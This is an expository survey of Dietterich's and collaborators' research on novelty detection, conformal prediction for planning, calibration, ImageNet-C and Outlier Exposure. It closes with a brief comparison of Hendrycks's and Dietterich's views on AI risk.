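Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by altering the pixels to raise any one logit, but they did not test this. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, using a network with 20 known and 180 novel classes. On this network, max logit distinguished known from novel classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

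Raising the logit was as easy as predicted. When the attacker altered only the novel images, a one-step attack cut AUROC to 0.12, and an attack with many small steps cut it to 0.01. At that score, the detector ranked nearly every novel image as more familiar than the known ones. Making known images look novel was harder, but the many-step attack still cut AUROC to 0.06.

The result changed when the attacker didn't know which images were novel and altered every image. Raising every logit left the ranking mostly intact, because known images gained as much familiarity as novel ones. Lowering every logit did more damage. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that how easily logits can be raised is not what matters for this kind of attacker.

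That conclusion depends on AUROC, which measures only how the scores rank. A deployed system compares each score with a fixed threshold. With strong enough changes, the typical altered novel image scored as more familiar than 99% of the original images, so it would pass almost any threshold chosen beforehand. The original prediction therefore holds for a deployed system even if the attacker knows nothing about the images. The tests covered one network and one set of photographs, and the strongest changes were visible.

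### Predicting how a plan will unfold

The user of a robot or a planning program may want to know in advance how its whole series of decisions will go. Dietterich and Hostetler studied this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a program repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, while chance partly determines what happens next. Given a starting situation and a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, their method outputs lower and upper limits on the total reward at every time step, so that the entire run stays between them with a chosen probability.

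The program runs the policy many times from random starting situations. It uses some of these runs to learn to predict a rough band for each starting situation. For each of the other runs, it measures how far the run falls outside its band at each time step, adjusts for some steps varying more than others, and keeps only the largest deviation. The conformal rule picks a threshold from these largest deviations, and the program widens the band accordingly. Because the threshold comes from the largest deviation in each run, the widened band covers the whole run and not just each step separately.

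Dietterich and Hostetler tried this on two simulations, one of controlling tamarisk, an invasive tree, along a small river network and one of battles in the video game StarCraft 2. They used four target probabilities and four amounts of data, for 16 settings per simulation, and checked the bands on 5,000 new runs. The rough bands never reached their target. The widened bands reached it in all 16 tamarisk settings but in only 6 of the StarCraft ones. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so bands built from an unlucky set can miss the target. A version with an extra margin for bad luck reached the target in all 16 StarCraft settings as well.

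Even in this successful case, the failures were clustered. With a target of 90%, about 10% of runs should leave the band. In 13 of the 21 starting situations where the blue army had at least ten more units than the red, the failure rate was significantly higher than that. With 20 blue units against 7 red ones, it was 37.7%. Easier battles offset these failures in the average. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warns against assuming that the guarantee applies to each case, and notes that other researchers have proved such a case-by-case guarantee impossible in general. The 2022 paper recommends checking where failures cluster and, given enough data, calibrating each region separately.

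In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) instead have the user set a target range for the final total, such as a maximum cost for clearing the tamarisk. At each step, the program estimates the probability that the total will end up in that range. If the probability drops too low, the program alerts the user while there is still time to add money or reinforcements.

Running the earlier kind of method backwards doesn't work, because its corrections can make the 80% and 90% bands identical, so that a given range no longer corresponds to a single probability. Guyer and Dietterich therefore corrected the probabilities instead of the limits. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the total will end below some value. The program checks how often the calibration runs ended below the model's 30% mark. If 40% of them did, it changes the estimate to 40%. It does this for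 both ends of the target range, then subtracts the lower end's probability from the upper end's to get the probability of success.

On the same two simulations, the stated probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of 1.3 percentage points in StarCraft and 0.4 in tamarisk. Guyer and Dietterich did not compare this with the uncorrected model, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the correction. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, but a program that monitors a whole run needs all its estimates to be reliable together. Both methods assume that new runs follow the same rules as the recorded ones, so a robot's estimate would carry no guarantee after a flat tyre if no recorded run included one.

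### Calibrating different inputs differently

As the StarCraft failures show, a system can be right on average but wrong for a recognisable group of cases. *Hidden Heterogeneity* (Wagstaff and Dietterich, 2022) illustrates this with a data set of 60% cats and 40% birds. A classifier that gives every animal a 60% chance of being a cat is perfectly calibrated on average, but counting legs would distinguish the cats from the birds. Standard corrections can't help, because they change all predictions of 60% in the same way.

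Wagstaff and Dietterich measure the problem by training a small new classifier on a group of calibration items with similar predicted probabilities. If the new classifier predicts much better than the original, the original has missed a difference within the group. They call the size of the improvement "hidden heterogeneity".

Their remedy takes a new item, the original classifier's probabilities for it, and a labelled calibration set, and outputs corrected probabilities. It finds calibration items that resemble the new one in both their measurements and the original predictions, then takes a vote among their labels, with closer items counting for more. It measures resemblance by training a random forest and counting how often two items end up in the same leaf of a tree. The method doesn't need the original training data, so it works even on a classifier bought from a company that keeps its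 data secret.

In their experiments, this method helped more where there was more hidden heterogeneity, and with enough calibration data it generally beat corrections that treat all items alike. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* reports the same underlying problem, that models with almost no average calibration error can be badly miscalibrated for particular values of an input.

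Dividing the data leaves fewer examples for each correction, which is a serious limit. As a rule of thumb, *SimplexUQ* (2026), a benchmark of conformal methods for predictions that consist of proportions, favours calibrating by group when hard and easy cases line up with a few broad groups. When each group has few examples, it favours a cautious overall correction, because calibrating on small groups can make results even worse for the worst-served cases. This supports Dietterich and Hostetler's advice to split the StarCraft battles, where the failures formed one large cluster, but only if each part still has plenty of recorded runs.

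### Large pretrained models

Dietterich's main hope for better features is foundation models, which developers train on as much data as they can collect. In his 2024 talk, he called the resulting improvement in features revolutionary. Such a model might never have been trained on a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, but it should still have features that distinguish a Onewheel from every vehicle in its training data.

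The experiment with 80 extra classes was a small test of this idea. Richer training greatly improved max logit, but the Mahalanobis method, which relies on distances, still scored only 0.59. The low score matters because Dietterich concluded in 2024 that noticing something truly new, like the elephant's wings, requires either distances or a model of which features occur together. But a foundation model learns from far more than 90 classes of tiny photographs, so distances may still work on its features.

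He also warned that the knowledge in large language models may be unreliable, and better features don't remove the need for calibration. Checking a model's overall confidence may not be enough, because if the model is overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another, the errors can cancel and leave almost no overall error, as *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) demonstrated on artificial data. The paper's method learns which inputs share the same error, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true pattern. Like Wagstaff and Dietterich's method, it learns from labelled examples, so it has little evidence about inputs unlike any of them.

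## How did these ideas reach the wider field of robustness research?

Dan Hendrycks was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he and Dietterich wrote two papers that researchers still build on in 2026. One introduced ImageNet-C, a test of how well image classifiers cope with noise, blur and bad weather. The other introduced Outlier Exposure, a way of training a classifier to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

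Dietterich served on Hendrycks's dissertation committee, though Hendrycks was not his doctoral student. The 2022 dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, lists Jacob Steinhardt as chair, Dawn Song as co-chair, and Dietterich as one of the two other members. Its introduction describes ImageNet-C as work on withstanding change and Outlier Exposure as work on detecting it. Its chapters are later papers, which Hendrycks wrote with other people.

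Hendrycks also influenced research at Oregon State. He and other colleagues proposed using max logit to detect novel images, and Dietterich and Guyer later developed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why that score works.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Researchers train a network on clean photographs and test it on the corrupted ones. Because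 the list is fixed, they can't pick only the corruptions on which their method does well.

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so the raw error rates are hard to combine. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

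CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, a much deeper network, and the mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7. But a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich separated the two effects by subtracting each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing by the same difference for AlexNet. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this relative measure, so corruption added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

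This conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose than ResNet-50, which classified 76.1% correctly. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50's loss was roughly a fifth smaller than AlexNet's. Some newer networks in the same paper also did better on the relative measure. ResNeXt-50's clean error was only one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's, but its relative score was 88.6, and a larger version reached 80.1.

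The paper's second test, ImageNet-P, changes a photograph slightly over about 30 frames and counts how often the network's answer changes between frames. When the photographs gradually changed size, the answer from ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed 15.6% of the time. One training method greatly reduced these changes, even though its designers had intended it as a defence against deliberate attacks and attackers had already defeated it.

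### Tuning to a fixed list

Researchers can raise their ImageNet-C scores by training on the same corruptions, but the scores are then a poor measure of how a network would handle a new one. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged such training and supplied four extra corruptions to use during development.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that these precautions were not enough. Many of the best methods relied on data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. An alteration can resemble a test corruption without being identical to it. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did better on motion blur.

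To measure the effect, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that least resembled those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets, 58.1% on the old one and 57.7% on the new one. All seven augmentation methods they tested did worse on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as their design or extra training data, did not do consistently worse.

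Even so, much of the improvement carried over to the new corruptions. The best combination of methods had an error rate of 48.3% on them, compared with 41.0% on ImageNet-C, but this was still more than nine points lower than the ordinary network's. Mintun and colleagues also found that the four development corruptions were too similar to the original 15 to reveal the problem.

The same difficulty arises whenever a number is used in place of a broad goal. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measured an extra property such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the measured score, but 59 gave no advice on how developers should use it.

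One remedy is to test on several lists of corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-C, on Mintun and colleagues' corruptions and on a third set that imitates three-dimensional effects. It also applies the 15 original corruptions to data for tasks such as outlining objects. *SwordBench* (2026) instead changes the test by leaving out the highest severity, because the corruption often hides the object. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises corruption benchmarks for not grouping corruptions by their physical causes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits ImageNet-C with making artificial corruptions a standard test, and describes a successor for models that handle both images and text.

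ImageNet-C scores have improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for Meta's image model of that name, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. That is about a third of ResNet-50's figure or less, whether the score is a plain error rate or is measured relative to AlexNet. The improvement came from a network with seven billion parameters trained on a vast collection of unlabelled images, which probably includes many grainy and blurred photographs. The network may therefore have already been trained on similar corruptions.

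### Outlier Exposure

The 2018 guarantee only sets a threshold, whereas Outlier Exposure improves the detector itself. Outlier Exposure builds on a simple method that Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published in 2016, which treats an input as suspicious if the classifier's highest probability is low. That method misses novel objects that the network classifies confidently.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed the network a large set of unrelated images, called outliers, during training. They added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

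loss = average of −log p(correct class) over the known images
+ λ × average of −(1/k) × [log p(class 1) + … + log p(class k)] over the outliers.

The first term rewards correct answers. The second is smallest when the network gives all *k* classes the same probability, so with ten classes it pushes the network towards 10% for each. The number λ is the weight on the second term, and was 0.5 for images.

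The network must then detect images from sources in neither set. The table shows the share of known images wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold is set so that 95% of novel images are detected.

| Known images | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
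| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The method also worked on text. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it cut the false alarm rate of a classifier of newsgroup posts from 42.4% to 4.9% at 90% detection.

Training with outliers also helped the network detect images quite different from those outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at rejecting emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of the known images as outliers, the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 outlier classes to 30 improved detection substantially, but going from 30 to 50 made almost no difference.

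### Which outliers?

Critics have focused on Outlier Exposure's dependence on extra data. *GAFD-CC* (2025) credits the method with pioneering the use of such data, but warns that networks can become biased towards the kinds of outlier they have seen. *BootOOD* (2025) says that even carefully chosen outliers may not help with novel classes that closely resemble the known ones. It avoids the problem by generating artificial outliers from the known data.

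Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested how much outlier data a detector needs, using a simpler task in which one class of photograph is normal and every other class is anomalous. On ImageNet, 256 random outlier images were enough to beat the best earlier methods, and a single well-chosen image gave an AUROC of 0.793. But random photographs were of little use for finding small defects in factory products, where a faulty screw looks almost exactly like a good one. Detectors also needed more outliers when the normal images were varied. A user can therefore manage with few outliers if the novel objects are obviously different, but needs relevant ones if the differences are subtle.

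Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach because a classifier's probabilities measure its uncertainty about which known class fits best, not about whether any of them fits. A network trained on cats and dogs might assign a high probability to "dog" for an aeroplane, yet split the probability between the two classes for an ordinary photograph that contains both animals.

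Outlier Exposure partly addresses this objection by training the network on examples from outside its classes, but the network may learn to recognise only outliers similar to those examples. Li and colleagues illustrate this limit with a related method that gives the classifier an extra class for unknown things. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

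They also found that Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most kinds of novel image, though not handwritten digits, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. ImageNet-C measures performance on this kind of change, so the method from one of the two joint papers can harm what the other measures. This result comes from one small network. A designer could also avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original network for classification and using a second copy, trained with Outlier Exposure, only to detect novel inputs, although running two networks takes more computing power.

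Larger models reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large pretrained model, on novel images that resemble ImageNet's classes. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both known and novel images, like Garrepalli's oracle, had an AUROC below 95%.

### Outlier Exposure in 2026

Researchers now build on Outlier Exposure and use it as a baseline. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared benchmark that supports 40 methods, puts methods that train on outliers in a separate category. *AP-OOD* (2026) adapts the idea to text, using a large collection of web pages as the outliers.

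In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed a variant that works on a network's features instead of its probabilities. It learns one set of patterns that describes the known images well and another that describes the outliers well, then checks which fits a new image better. Their figures aren't comparable with those from 2018 because they reverse the earlier measure, giving the share of novel images that pass as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known images.

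| Method | Trains on outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability (2016) | No | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Original Outlier Exposure | Yes | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| Shen and colleagues' variant | Yes | 4.4% | 36.3% |

On ImageNet, the original method does worse than Mahalanobis++, which improves on the distance method that did badly in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. The new variant does best on both data sets, but it still misses more than a third of novel images on ImageNet. Its performance also depends on the choice of outliers. It missed 63.6% of novel images when Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known ones and took the outliers from 800 others.

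### Test problems, a review and workshops

Besides Hendrycks's work, the group's ideas also spread through a 2013 benchmark paper by Emmott, Das and others. Liznerski and colleagues credit that paper with recommending the test in which one class is normal and the rest are anomalies, and say that virtually all papers on deep anomaly detection at leading conferences use it. If so, the test may be the group's most widely adopted idea, although the usual version omits the original's variations in how rare and how subtle the anomalies are.

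This credit comes partly from Dietterich's own collaborators. Lukas Ruff, Robert Vandermeulen, Marius Kloft and Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, had written a long review with him and three others, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2021). It showed that many deep methods share principles with older ones, such as estimating how densely data fill a region or measuring how well a model can reconstruct an item. Hendrycks and Dietterich also helped organise a series of workshops on uncertainty and robustness at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Liznerski and colleagues presented an early version of *Exposing Outlier Exposure* at the 2021 workshop.

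The evidence for influence varies in strength. Shen and colleagues changed the Outlier Exposure method and measured the result, so their work clearly depends on it. The DINOv3 team used ImageNet-C to measure a model built by other means, which shows that the test is useful but not that it shaped the model. A citation alone is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues cite ImageNet-C in their introduction as an example of research on natural changes to images, but their argument does not depend on it. The Outlier Exposure paper mentions the 2018 guarantee as related work but does not use its algorithm, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich helped write both papers.

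### Earlier and parallel work

Several of the main ideas began elsewhere. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, titled his 2008 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". Dietterich gave his own presidential address eight years later.

Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and colleagues formally defined open set recognition in 2013. They pointed out that an ordinary classifier assigns labels even to regions far from any training example, and proposed penalising it for doing so. The same fault made the insect classifier label leaves as insects. Boult's group continued independently of Oregon State, and in 2018 Akshay Raj Dhamija, Manuel Günther and Boult published a loss function that, like Outlier Exposure, pushes a network towards equal probabilities on unknown inputs.

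Hendrycks had also started before he worked with Dietterich. His 2016 paper with Gimpel supplied the score that Outlier Exposure improves and a way of testing detectors with existing classification data. Outlier Exposure's equal-probabilities target came from Kimin Lee and colleagues, who had trained networks on artificial outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues added evidence that large and varied collections of real data work better. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 37.3% with Lee and colleagues' artificial outliers, and adding real outliers cut it to 11.8%.

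Corruption tests predate ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers had shared collections of noisy recordings since 2000, and that others had already compared how well people and neural networks recognize noisy and blurred images. ImageNet-C gave image researchers a shared list of corruptions and a standard score.

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SAIL-ON, a programme on AI systems that adapt to novelty. Boult and Scheirer were among the researchers who developed a formal theory of novelty for it. Because SAIL-ON funded several groups, it is better evidence of broad interest in the problem than of any one group's influence.

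### Different views of existential risk

Hendrycks and Dietterich share methods but have emphasised different dangers. Hendrycks became executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and in 2023 organised a one-sentence public statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. The host says Hendrycks favours "defense in depth", which means combining several safeguards because any one may fail.

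Dietterich's statements from 2015 to 2018 concern more immediate dangers. In a 2015 article, he and Horvitz discussed software errors, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, the difficulty of sharing control between people and machines, and social and economic effects. His 2016 address and his 2018 note on organisations raised related concerns. All three came out years before the extinction statement, so they show a difference in emphasis rather than a rejection of Hendrycks's view.
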